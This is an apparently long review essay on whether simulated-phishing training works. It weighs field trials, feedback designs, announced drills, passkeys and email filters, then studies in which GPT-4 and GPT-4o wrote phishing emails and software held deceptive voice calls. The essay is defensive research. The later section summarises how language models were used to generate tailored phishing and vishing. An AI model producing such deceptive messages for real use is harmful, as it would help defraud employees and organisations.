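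Tóth and colleagues designed their study partly in response to Lain's, in which the lesson was voluntary. At the holding company's 20 subsidiaries, anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The share who fell for an email averaged 4.2% in the last quarter, about half of January's 8.5%, but the study, like Hillman's, had no untrained group for comparison.

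They also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email did not fall for another, and conclude that feedback made employees 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. The conclusion doesn't follow, because most people who fall for one fake email don't fall for a second, with or without feedback. In Lain's trial, where half the participants had no training, 69% of those who clicked did so only once.

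During hiring periods, newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those who fell for a simulated phishing email. Perhaps longer-serving staff had learned from the programme. But newcomers also don't yet know what a normal company message looks like, which would produce the same gap without any training.

The best evidence for embedded training comes from a trial at a large health company in Florida, because that trial had a control group. In three waves between July 2021 and March 2022, the company sent nearly 11,000 employees two fake emails, two weeks apart, and randomly chose who would get feedback on the first. In the feedback group, employees who fell for the first email saw a page with advice, and those who ignored it got a message a week later that congratulated them and encouraged them to report such emails.

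Feedback helped both people who had fallen for the first email and people who had ignored it. Among those who had fallen for it, 40% of the people with feedback fell for the second email, compared with 50% of those without. Among those who had ignored it, 20% of the people with feedback fell for the second, compared with 22% of those without, and the share who reported the second email rose from 7% to 10% with feedback.

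### Why the results differ

The ten-point gain in Florida covers only people who had already fallen for an email, while the 1.7-point gain in San Diego covers everyone. About 9% of the Florida employees fell for the first email, so their ten-point gain amounts to about 0.9 points across the whole workforce. The message to the people who ignored the email adds about 1.6 points, because they were 80% of the staff. The total is about 2.5 points, much closer to San Diego's result, and most of it came from writing to people who hadn't clicked.

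The last column of the table gives the difference between trained and untrained staff for studies with a control group, and the change from the first round to the end of the study for the others.

| Study | Control group | Time covered | Change in click rate, all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo and colleagues | Yes | 3 months | −1.5 points, may be chance |
| Lain and colleagues | Yes | 15 months | +0.9 points |
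| Ho and colleagues | Yes | 8 months | −1.7 points |
| Florida health company | Yes | 2 weeks | −2.5 points |
| Rozema and Davis | Yes, but small | Up to 3 months | +0.7 points, may be chance |
| Tóth and colleagues | No | 12 months | −4.3 points |
| Hillman and colleagues | No | 6 months | −18 points |

Results differ most clearly by whether a study had a control group. The two studies without one report the largest improvements, and both used different emails in different months. Some of their improvement may be real, but at San Diego changing the email alone could move the click rate by more than 18 points.

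The effect of training may also fade with time. The Florida company tested people two weeks after the first email, when they probably still remembered it. Caputo and colleagues suspected that the effect disappears sometime between 28 days, the period Kumaraguru's team tested, and the three months in their own trial. That would fit the quiz studies, but none of these field trials tested the same lesson at several intervals, so how quickly the effect fades is unknown.

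The findings also depend on which outcome is measured. Reporting rose in Florida among people who had ignored the first email, and it more than doubled at the Israeli institution. It barely changed at the fintech firm, and the San Diego researchers didn't study it because the hospital had several channels for reports. It may be easier for employers to teach people to report than to teach them not to click. So far, only the Florida result supports this with a control group, and only over two weeks.

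My own reading of the table would be easier to defend if the trials had tested the same lesson, which they did not.

### What none of the trials measured

The trials counted clicks, passwords entered on fake pages, and reported emails, but none measured whether training prevented real compromises, such as stolen accounts or fraudulent payments. To conclude from these counts that training reduces losses, an employer has to assume that people respond to real attacks as they do to simulated ones, and that a fall in clicks leads to a similar fall in damage.

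Real compromises are rare, so a trial would need a very large number of people to detect whether training prevents them. Suppose that one employee in a hundred suffers a compromise each year and that training prevents an eighth of these. A trial would need more than 90,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The groups would also affect each other, since a report from a trained employee can lead the security team to block an attack on an untrained one.

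The closest thing to evidence on real incidents is a survey of 7,089 organisations in Korea, which Ho and colleagues cite. Organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But they probably also invested in better filters and more security staff, so the correlation doesn't show whether training reduced incidents.

During the last five months of Lain's trial, employees made 918 reports of genuine phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the researchers identified 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. This is good evidence for giving staff a report button, but it doesn't show that the training helped, because the researchers did not compare reports of genuine phishing from trained and untrained employees.

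The trials also left out the kind of fraud that cost Arup its money. The company in Lain's trial had planned a simulated email from its chief executive, like those fraudsters use to obtain payments, but cancelled it because it caused too much confusion inside the company.

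## Which part of the exercise teaches, and whether deception is needed

A simulated attack affects an employee who falls for it in several ways. Suppose she types her password into a fake page about renewing her building pass. A screen tells her that she made a mistake, which is feedback, and lists the clues she missed, which is teaching content. For some days afterwards she remembers that fake emails exist, so the exercise is also a reminder. She may worry that her manager will hear about it, and the mistake surprises her because nobody warned her.

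Most of the trials described so far compared this whole package with doing nothing, so the small gains they found could come from any part of it. Some programmes combine even more. Tóth and colleagues sent each person up to ten different emails in a year and made everyone who failed take a course, so nobody can tell whether the repetition or the course made the difference. If the lesson produces the gains, employers should write better lessons, but if the reminder does, they might be able to remind people without tricking them.

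### Lessons, reminders and threats

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effects of the exercise's parts. They worked with a Swiss company of about 60,000 employees that already ran simulated phishing. The company picked 4,554 employees at random, and between August and October 2021 each of them got three fake emails in random order, at least two weeks apart. One announced new time-tracking software, and another asked people to renew their building pass. The researchers counted a failure only when somebody entered login details.

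One experiment randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 500, combining three ways of training with three kinds of incentive. People who failed a simulated attack got the company's usual training page immediately, an email the next morning with a link to it, or no training. For the incentive, participants got warning emails, the chance to earn a reward for reporting, or neither.

The warning emails make the design informative. After a first failure, employees received an email saying that another would mean compulsory training. After a second, they had a week to complete that training. Their managers received copies of both emails. The first warning therefore contained a reminder and a threat, but no advice on spotting phishing.

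About a quarter of the participants failed at least once. The table shows how many of those people failed repeatedly.

| What people got after failing | People who failed at least once | Failed two of the three tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning emails | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page and warning emails | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
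| Email with training link next morning | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |

All four treatments did better than no treatment by a statistically significant margin, but the researchers found no reliable differences among the four in how often people gave away login details. Warnings reduced clicks more than the training page did. Of the people who got only warnings, 6.6% clicked on all three emails, compared with 12.6% of those who got only the training page and 15.0% of those who got nothing. Lain and colleagues conclude that the content of the training page adds little and that training works mainly as a periodic reminder.

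The design doesn't quite support that conclusion because, as the researchers acknowledge, every reminder came with either a lesson or a threat. An email copied to one's manager could work through fear alone, and there is some evidence that fear is powerful. At a medium-sized manufacturing company, researchers randomly chose who would be punished for falling for a fake email. The punished employees got a visit from the security team, temporarily lost access to the internal network, had to explain themselves in writing, and learned that their performance review might suffer. They fell for a second fake email 25 percentage points less often than people who had made the same mistake without punishment, but still about twice as often as colleagues who had resisted the first email.

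The Swiss interviews fit the reminder theory better. The researchers spoke to 25 volunteers, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests. Almost none had read the training page. Some said they had no time, and others closed it once they realized the email was a test. The few who did read it said they already knew the rules, although they had fallen for all three emails. One described getting through a full inbox by clicking "Next, next, next". Many said they needed an occasional reminder. If these people are typical, the problem is inattention, and a page that lists the clues again doesn't address it.

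Some participants had also misunderstood the exercise. One thought that the training page was a feature the IT department had built to protect staff. The researchers had suspected this misunderstanding after their earlier trial, in which trained staff clicked more. Another participant was sure that both emails were bad and opened them anyway. Most interviewees thought well of the exercises, but they were volunteers at a company that had run such tests for years. The interviewees disagreed about compulsory training, which some saw as a burden on top of their other courses.

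The reminder theory could also explain why a lesson's effect might fade with time, since workers may lose alertness rather than knowledge. The Swiss emails came weeks apart, whereas the earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, which found no benefit, spread eight emails over 15 months. But San Diego's hospital sent one every month and still gained less than two points, so spacing can't fully explain the difference.

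#### Compulsory lessons, later lessons and chocolate

People in the warning groups who failed twice had to take the training, so the researchers could check whether compulsion helps the most susceptible staff. They found no significant benefit, but only about 20 people in the warnings-only group failed twice or more, so the comparison could have missed even a large one. A bigger study at a US healthcare institution, covering 5,416 employees and 20 fake emails, had a similar result. The institution made repeat offenders take a course. Click rates fell among offenders and other staff alike, with no sign that the course made offenders improve faster. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, and offenders differed from other staff to begin with.

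Training the next morning worked about as well as training on the spot. That is a problem for the theory behind embedded training, which holds that people learn best in the moment of their mistake. The comparison is slightly confounded, though, because supervisors were supposed to make sure that people completed the delayed training within a week, whereas the immediate training page was voluntary.

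The reward, a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, had no visible effect. Among people who could earn chocolates but got no training, 25.6% failed at least one test, compared with 24.9% of those who got no treatment, and they didn't report more emails than the untreated group. Few interviewees had noticed the offer, and several thought reporting was part of their job. A larger reward might work, but this trial gives no reason to expect that.

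### Does failing a test become a habit?

A simulated attack could also do harm if people who click and see only a friendly web page learn that clicking is safe. Hydari and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of 19,341 university staff who received up to 17 rounds of simulated phishing between June 2016 and February 2020.

In the raw figures, 20% of the people who clicked in one round clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. One explanation is that clicking and seeing the page that followed formed a habit, which made people more likely to click again. The other is that people differ in lasting ways, such as their workload or caution, and the clickers would have clicked again anyway.

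Lasting differences between workers can easily look like a habit. Suppose that a fifth of the staff click on 30% of all fake emails, that everybody else clicks on 5%, and that the tests never change anyone's behavior. In a typical round, 10% of the staff click, and three-fifths of those clickers belong to the click-prone fifth. In the next round, 20% of the clickers click again, compared with 9% of the non-clickers. These rates match the university's figures, even though nobody in the example has formed a habit.

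To separate the two explanations, Hydari and colleagues made two corrections. The first was for each person's history, since someone who has clicked often is more likely to click now, and therefore to see a lesson now. The researchers gave extra weight to cases that a person's history made unlikely, such as a click by someone who rarely clicks, until clickers and non-clickers had similar histories on average. The second was for each person's lasting tendency to click. Because this can't be observed directly, the researchers used stand-ins, including the person's response to their first fake email, their department and their type of job.

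Without either correction, a click seems to raise the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. Correcting only for history reduces this to 9.8 points, correcting only for lasting differences reduces it to 1.4, and correcting for both reduces it to 7.1. The researchers consider 1.4 to 7.1 points the plausible range. The model that gives 1.4 also allows for a personal baseline beyond the stand-ins, but the usual software can't combine that with the weights. The model that gives 7.1 has to rely on the stand-ins alone, so its estimate of habit includes any difference they miss. The range therefore reflects uncertainty about the method, not a margin of error in the usual sense.

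If the true figure is near 1.4 points, nearly 90% of the raw gap comes from existing differences between employees. Most repeat clickers would then be people in exposed or overloaded jobs, and an employer would do better to protect their accounts than to repeat the lesson. But even this low estimate is above zero, so clicking and then seeing the lesson left people no safer than if they hadn't clicked, and probably a little less safe.

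#### Which pages removed the effect

The university changed its teaching page from round to round, so Hydari and colleagues could compare designs. With the plainest pages, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by about 6.2 percentage points. With pages that used warning language or simple rules of thumb, the increase was about 1.3 points. When such a page also urged people to report suspicious emails and explained how, the effect disappeared (0.1 points). Showing the fake email with its clues marked made things slightly worse.

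This suggests that people need a jolt and one clear instruction more than an explanation. But the university didn't assign the pages at random. It used the emotional or rule-of-thumb style only from November 2018 on, and nearly all the pages that urged reporting also date from those last two years. Any other change there in that period could look like the effect of a better page. The emotional style also appeared only after emails that played on curiosity, and people who fell for such emails were less likely to click again in any case. Employers still have good reason to try such pages, ideally on a random half of their staff.

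Two other findings count against the idea that the lessons taught people to recognise tactics. The researchers recorded whether each email relied on authority, urgency, money, curiosity or the appearance of an internal message. A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 points when the two emails shared none of these tactics, and by 11.1 points when their tactics were identical. If the lessons had taught tactics, people who had just had a lesson on an urgent email should have done best against another urgent email, but they did worst. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were also slightly more likely to click next time than those who left within ten. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a harmless page emboldens people. Alternatively, some employees may be especially prone to one kind of lure, and slower readers may differ from faster ones in other ways.

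### Feedback for everyone

On-the-spot lessons also reach only the people who click, as the San Diego trial showed. The University of South Florida (2025) announced a study in *MIS Quarterly* in which Dezhi Yin, Matthew Mullarkey, Gert-Jan de Vreede and Moez Limayem ran three randomised field experiments with thousands of students. They compared embedded training, which corrects people on the spot, with "non-embedded training", in which everyone gets feedback some time after the test. The later feedback to everyone worked better. The same researchers had reported a single experiment on the idea a year earlier in *Timing of Feedback After Phishing Simulations* (Yin, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2024).

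De Vreede's employer, the Stevens Institute of Technology, explains the result by saying that correcting people on the spot embarrasses them and makes them defensive. That may be true, but how many people were reached could account for much of the result. In the Florida trial too, most of the gain came from writing to people who hadn't clicked. Timing seems to matter less, because the next-morning email in Switzerland did no worse than the immediate page.

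The training vendor KnowBe4 supported the *MIS Quarterly* study. The company has an interest in showing that simulations can teach, although the result also counts against the on-the-spot lessons that the industry has long recommended. This interest is a reason to repeat the study without vendor support. Students also differ from employees, who have managers and more to lose.

Giving feedback to everyone is apparently both the more effective design and the more open one. A message telling all recipients that last week's email was a test, and how they could have spotted it, comes close to a debriefing.

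### Reminding people beforehand

If the exercise works mainly as a reminder, employers could send the reminder before an attack and leave out the test. The little evidence on this is discouraging or unclear. In a Dutch shopping district, researchers gave some of 290 visitors a leaflet warning them about phishing and telling them never to share personal or banking information. They then asked the visitors for their email address and nine digits of their bank account number. Across all groups, 79% gave the address and 44% gave the digits, and the leaflet made no difference. However, answering a stranger's questionnaire is quite different from responding to an email at work.

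The most relevant workplace test took place in a large Norwegian hospital. Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (2026), invited about 830 staff to fill in a questionnaire. Half of the invitations led to a version with an extra message meant to make people uncomfortable about the gap between what they know about phishing and what they do. The researchers then sent everybody a fake email that exploited a current geopolitical crisis. Of the people who had seen the message, 44% clicked, compared with 65% of those who had filled in the questionnaire without it.

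A fall of 21 points would make this one of the most effective measures in the literature, but it is the difference between 14 clicks among 32 people and 22 among 34. The margin of error runs from a fall of 45 points to a rise of 3, and the researchers' main test found no significant difference. Among the 753 staff who never answered the questionnaire, 53% clicked. Like the comparison group, they had not received the message, yet their click rate was 12 points lower, a gap more than half the size of the apparent effect. People who don't answer questionnaires may differ from those who do, but chance alone can easily produce such a gap when one group has only 34 people.

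The researchers would have needed about 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 21 points. Small studies with impressive percentages are common in this field, and this one is unusual mainly because the researchers were open about the uncertainty.

### Practising without a trick

Google's security blog post *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) makes the best-known case for giving up deception. It describes how early fire tests in the late 19th and early 20th centuries sometimes surprised a building's occupants as though the fire were real, and were more likely to injure people than to save them. Survival improved when builders added wider doors, push bars, firebreaks and lit exit signs. Drills announced in advance replaced the surprise tests.

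Google suggests the same change for phishing. Its sample email begins "Hello! I am a Phishing Email." and says it is a drill. It describes what a real attacker might ask the reader to do, such as give up a password or run a suspicious command, and asks the reader to report the message in the way the company prefers. Auditors still get figures, including how many people completed the exercise, how soon the first report came in, and how many reports arrived within one, four, eight and 24 hours.

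Google has a direct interest in the question because FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, requires it to run phishing tests every year. It complains that these tests flood its security team with thousands of needless reports and make employees feel that the team is tricking them. Google cites evidence, such as the earlier Lain trial, that deceptive tests do little, but it gives no trial results for announced drills. Lain and colleagues also suggest drills but didn't test them either.

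The nearest evidence concerns practice in which people know that the messages are fake. People who played an online game called Anti-Phishing Phil for 15 minutes got better at recognising fraudulent websites, but no better than people who had used other teaching materials, and they were tested immediately afterwards. At the fintech firm described in the last section, interactive exercises in spotting phishing added almost nothing to the effect of video lectures. So there is no good evidence that open practice reduces clicking. But deceptive practice reduces it by only about two percentage points, so an employer that switched to open drills would lose little.

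A drill clearly can't give workers practice in noticing phishing, because the message is labelled as phishing. The Swiss interviewees failed at noticing, since they knew the clues but weren't thinking about phishing when the email arrived. A drill does give practice in reporting, and it reminds everyone, not just those who click. If the reminder theory is right, that should capture much of the benefit, but this would have to be tested in a trial.

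#### Making reports easy

Reporting is a more promising skill to practise than not clicking, because it doesn't require everybody to get it right, and training 100 people until none of them ever clicks is unrealistic. Suppose each recipient independently has a 5% chance of reporting a phishing email. If the email reaches 100 people, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. If it reaches 20 people, the chance is 64%, and doubling the individual rate to 10% raises it to 88%.

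An employer can raise the report rate without deceiving anyone, by adding a report button to the mail program and telling people what happened to their reports. But colleagues can't report a tailored message sent only to one person in the payroll office, so stopping that attack depends on that person. Every extra report also takes somebody's time, as it did at the bank whose staff reported more harmless emails than malicious ones.

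### Sign-in that a fake page cannot steal

Google's larger point is that builders made fires less deadly mainly by changing the buildings. The equivalent for phishing is a login that works only on the genuine site. A passkey is a secret that a phone or computer stores for one website. When the employee signs in, the site sends a random number. The device checks the site's address and, if it matches, signs the number with the secret, which never leaves the device. On a fake site the address doesn't match, so the device doesn't sign anything, however convincing the page looks.

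Passwords don't have this protection, and neither do the codes that many companies send by text message. An employee can type both into a fake page, and the attacker can enter them on the real one within seconds. Google says that, thanks to defences like passkeys, it hasn't seriously had to worry about password phishing for nearly a decade. This is Google's own account, but passkeys don't depend on employees' alertness, which training has failed to improve.

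Filters and warnings have more trial evidence behind them. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, sent simulated phishing to 7,044 email accounts at a German university hospital and compared 11 technical measures. They counted how many people started to use the fake login page:

| Measure | Fall in use of the fake login page |
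|---|---|
| Sending the email to the spam folder, or putting an explicit phishing warning in it | 81–94% |
| Disabling the links in the email | 61% |
| Marking the email as external in both the subject line and the sender field | 58% |
| Marking it as external with a banner | 53% |
| Showing a warning page after the click | 44% |
| Marking it as external in only one of the two places | No significant effect |

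The researchers estimated that a member of staff had a 6.5% chance of using the fake login within 12 hours. At that rate, an attacker who delivers 69 emails has a 99% chance that at least one person uses it. The attacker would need 79 emails if training cut the individual risk by an eighth, about what it did for clicks at San Diego, and about 700 if a warning cut the risk by 90%.

The researchers knew which emails were fake, so they could apply the spam folder and the explicit warning to all of them. A real filter has to recognise an attack first, so it won't always apply these measures when they are needed. External tags avoid this problem because they go on all outside mail, but staff may stop noticing a label they see on hundreds of ordinary messages.

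These measures don't stop every kind of social engineering. A passkey wouldn't have saved Arup, because its employee made the payments without signing in to anything. Nor does a passkey stop somebody from running a malicious file, or a help desk from giving an impostor a new login. For payments, a similar safeguard is a rule that no single person can complete a large transfer. Google recommends this kind of approval by several people for sensitive actions on its own systems.

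### What only surprise can show

The best argument for unannounced tests is that people behave differently when they expect a test. Employers want to know how a tired employee responds to a plausible message about pay on a Friday afternoon, and an announced drill or a questionnaire will not show them. In the Norwegian study, what staff said about their security habits matched their behaviour rather poorly. Lain and colleagues did not tell participants about their study in advance because notice could have changed their behaviour, and an ethics board accepted this reason. Even the case for technical defences depends on surprise, because Tolsdorf and colleagues could measure the effect of a warning banner only by sending people fake emails.

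Defenders of unannounced tests also say that they teach better. One Swiss interviewee thought that people learn most from making a mistake themselves, and that an internal email is the safest place to make it. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), staff at a small firm rated the simulated phishing exercise as the most effective of the methods they had experienced. But people are poor judges of what changes their own behaviour, and the university staff who made the mistake and saw the lesson later clicked more often. A better argument is that staff stay alert if any email might be a test. The trials can't rule this out, because none of them included an untested group for comparison.

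Measurement is a much stronger argument for deception, but it justifies less than most employers practise. To estimate a click rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, an organisation with 20,000 employees needs to test only about 830 of them, chosen at random. San Diego's hospital could have measured its vulnerability by testing a random sample once or twice a year, without recording names and with a message to all the recipients afterwards, and most of its staff would have gone years without a trick email. Small employers gain less from sampling. A firm of 500 people would have to test about 320 of them for the same precision, or about 110 for a margin of five points.

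## How well AI-made attacks deceive, and whether practice against them helps

The case for training staff with AI-made simulations rests on the claims that AI makes attackers' messages and calls more convincing, and that people who practise against AI-made attacks become harder to fool. Evidence for the first claim doesn't settle the second. If a cloned voice fools nearly everybody, people may badly need practice, or there may be nothing in the voice that practice could teach them to hear.

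### A language model against a professional writer

Researchers have tested the claim about attackers several times since 2024. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, compared emails written by GPT-4 with those written by a communications professional at a large public university. Each of the 9,129 employees, including student workers, received one of six fake emails. The professional and GPT-4 each wrote three, from identical instructions. The emails claimed to come from a supervisor asking for details about professional development, an events office taking reservations for solar eclipse glasses, or an unknown colleague with a job offer. All of them imitated lateral phishing, in which an attacker writes from a hacked account inside the organisation.

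The table gives shares of all recipients, including those who never opened the email.

| Email | Clicked, professional | Clicked, GPT-4 | Entered data, professional | Entered data, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

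GPT-4 got clearly more clicks than the professional only with the eclipse email. Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but its t-value of 1.84 is just below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. Each writer produced only one email per topic, so the eclipse result may reflect one unusually effective email. The researchers also lightly edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in subject, personal detail and urgency, which would tend to shrink any difference between them.

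An email's story affected clicks much more than its author did. The supervisor's request drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, whoever wrote it. Supervisors clicked about as often as staff overall (11.4% against 11.5%). This is a problem because attackers need a supervisor's hacked account to send the most effective of these emails.

So GPT-4 roughly matched a professional. This was a change from GPT-3, whose emails had fooled fewer people than human-written phishing in an earlier experiment that Bethany and colleagues cite. It also matters to attackers who could never have afforded a professional. But it doesn't mean that AI-written emails deceive people better than a professional's do.

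A questionnaire went to the 463 people who had entered data, and only 34 answered. They agreed most strongly that the internal address had influenced them. All but one said they had checked whether the email was legitimate, usually by looking at the address and the wording, and some had looked for typing errors. The sample is small, and people who have just been caught may exaggerate how careful they were. Still, awareness courses teach these checks, and a checklist of flaws can reassure people when the attacker hasn't made any.

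### Messages tailored to one person

Comparing single emails leaves out what AI does most easily, writing a different one for each target. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US for their name, employer, job title and duties, the first name of a coworker, and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each participant, at four levels of detail, from using only the employer's name to using everything. Participants, who knew that all the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

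With only the employer's name, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time, and with full detail this rose to 43.0%. The two levels in between were about 36%, and neither differed clearly from the lowest, so modest tailoring may not help an attacker much.

Detail also made people less likely to report the email. Reports fell from about 25% to 16% of all responses, and from 37% to 28% of responses in which people did not choose the link. An attacker who tailors messages may therefore get more clicks and leave everyone else with fewer warnings.

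These are stated intentions, so they can't be read as forecasts. Participants chose the link in nearly a third of their responses to the least detailed emails, even though they knew the emails were phishing, so many of them must have answered as though they didn't know. They also supplied the personal details themselves. A real attacker has to guess some of these, and wrong guesses made the emails less convincing. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because they never wrote any. In about a third of the comments on personal details, participants said the details made them suspicious.

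For evidence about behaviour, Francia and colleagues cite a field experiment by Czybik and others, who had a language model write emails from information found on the web, sent them to around 7,700 people, and counted clicks. Francia and colleagues include it among findings that a phishing email fits its recipient better when it uses details of that person's role and work.

For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models write nearly 18,000 emails using personal rather than workplace details, taken from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. The researchers sent none of the emails, but had 70 volunteers rate a small selection. Half the volunteers judged AI-written emails and half judged real phishing, with ordinary office emails mixed in. On a five-point scale of suspiciousness, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing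 4.44. The volunteers who saw the AI emails found them slightly less suspicious than the genuine office emails, which they rated 3.11.

The gap is large, but there are two reasons to expect a smaller one in practice. The real phishing emails came from a database of ones people had reported, so the comparison left out any that nobody had noticed. The raters also weren't the targets. A typical generated email mentioned between 17 and 50 people, places, organisations and the like, of which only one or two came from the target's own posts. The model had made up most of the rest. Only the target would know that an invented friend doesn't exist, and participants in the workplace survey gave this kind of mismatch as a reason for distrust.

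The language models in these email studies all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results probably understate how well attackers can write now. But I don't expect newer models to change the overall picture for email much, because the difference in results between a good story and a poor one was already several times larger than the difference between writers.

### Phone calls that hold a conversation

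AI can now make deceptive phone calls that used to need a human caller. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built software that phones people, listens and answers in a synthetic voice. They recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of an invented company. Each took three calls. Two were harmless, and in the other, the software tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number, all fictitious. The researchers did not tell participants that the callers were machines.

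Of the 240, 124 (52%) gave the secret away. The researchers had recruited four groups of 60, one after another, and given each a stronger warning than the last:

| What participants heard beforehand | Share who disclosed the secret |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 77% |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 38% |
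| A new video, which added that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company | 33% |

People role-playing with invented secrets have nothing to lose, so the 52% is weak evidence about real secretaries. The study shows that automated calls can work, but it had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether they work better than human ones. The table shows that a plain rule helped, since disclosure halved between the group with no warning and the group with a list of things never to give out, although nobody had practised anything or learned to recognise a synthetic voice. The final, more dramatic video added only three more refusals, which may be chance. However, participants had heard the warnings minutes earlier, and a rule learned at an annual course would have faded more.

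#### Telling a synthetic voice from a real one

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short openings of scam calls to 22 people in the US. AI voices spoke half of them, and people read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners identified 37.5% correctly, but the researchers counted every "unsure" answer as wrong, so this score can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. On a separate measure of how well they could tell AI from human voices, which accounts for their tendency to favour one answer, listeners scored about zero, no better than guessing.

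Many listeners took pauses, stumbles and words like "um" as proof that a speaker was human, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both human and AI speakers. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human, and the most common answer for five of the eight human clips was AI. The nine people who had attended a security awareness programme got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

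With 22 listeners and only two human speakers, this is weak evidence about people in general, and the wider literature is more encouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of people judging fake voices. Many found that people were right 60% to 80% of the time, and the system that produced the voice could shift accuracy by up to 20%. One of the poorer results is the most relevant to workplaces. When researchers cloned the voice of a professor whom the listeners knew, the listeners recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time. An employer or a criminal who clones a manager's voice is also imitating someone the listeners know.

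### Learning to spot fake pictures

Whether practice helps is much harder to answer. The closest evidence comes from online experiments in which people learn to recognise AI-made pictures.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson among 1,200 Americans. Participants then judged 15 pictures, ten of them fake. People without a lesson recognised 61.3% of the fakes. Those who had read a list of typical errors, such as extra fingers, recognised 68.8%, and those who saw the same list with example pictures recognised 74.3%, the best result in the main study.

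The lesson most like a simulated attack didn't help. People judged pictures one at a time and learned after each whether they had been right, but got no advice on what to look for. They then recognised 60.0% of the fakes, slightly fewer than people who had no lesson. Apparently, telling people they were fooled isn't enough if they don't know what gave the fake away.

After two weeks, none of the five groups was reliably better than the untrained group at recognising fakes. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 600 new participants, the illustrated list still helped after two weeks, and people recognised 77.5% of fakes with it, compared with 68.9% without it. The effect may well last, but the evidence is mixed.

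In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a short video, followed by practice questions with explained answers, to teach 524 people to recognise fake faces. Five months later, 342 of them took the test again, and their accuracy hadn't fallen significantly. Part of the second test reused pictures from the first, but they did about as well on 20 new ones. Some of the lasting improvement might still come from familiarity with the test, since the study had no untrained group. The people who came back may also have been keener than those who didn't.

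The same study has the best evidence for making practice resemble the real threat. It used faces from five image generators, and gave some people a general lesson covering all five and others a lesson on only the generator they would be tested on. For single pictures made with GPT-5, the general lesson raised accuracy from 75.1% to 75.7%, while the matched lesson raised it from 82.0% to 93.9%. With another recent generator, the general lesson lowered accuracy. For three of the five generators, the general lesson also made people doubt real photographs more often, which the matched lessons did not.

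Before any training, people recognised faces from GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as fake more easily than faces from StyleGAN2, a 2020 system. The newer faces looked too perfect. People can therefore still spot some fakes, although developers can remove this flaw once it is widely known.

### Why this may not carry over to a live call

Participants in these experiments knew that some of the pictures were fake, and they could look for a strange earring for as long as they liked, with nobody waiting for an answer. An employee on the phone hears each sentence once, has no reason to think about fakes, and has to keep talking. Most of the visual clues don't exist in a voice, and the clues people listen for instead, such as hesitation and emotion, misled the listeners in the vishing experiment.

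Distraction alone may matter less than expected. When Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to newsreaders' voices, some of them cloned, the task did not generally make them worse at spotting the clones. But the task did not put them under social pressure, as a caller posing as the finance director could by getting annoyed when they hesitated.

Two-thirds of the pictures in the 13-point experiment were fake, but nearly all calls at work are genuine, so even a well-trained employee would wrongly suspect many callers. Suppose that one call in a thousand is fake, and that she does as well with voices as the best-trained group did with pictures, recognising 74% of fakes but also mistaking 20% of genuine items for fakes. Over a thousand calls, she would have a 74% chance of catching the one impostor, but she would also suspect about 200 genuine callers.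 She couldn't work like that, and would soon learn to ignore her suspicions, roughly as the Arup employee did.

### The argument from realism

Vendors and security teams can accept all this and still argue that AI-made simulations are the answer, because they put people in the situation itself instead of showing them pictures. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

- Attackers use AI-made messages and calls that are harder to recognise than the emails in ordinary exercises.
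- People get better at resisting the kind of attack they practise against.
- The employer's imitation is close enough to real attacks for the skill to carry over.
- The improvement is worth more than what the employer could get by simpler means.

The premise that attackers can use AI to deceive people is fairly well supported. Two years ago, AI-written emails were about as good as a professional's. Software can hold a phone conversation, and criminals have used cloned voices. It's less clear that these attacks are harder to recognise than a skilled human's, but skilled humans don't write most of the emails in ordinary exercises.

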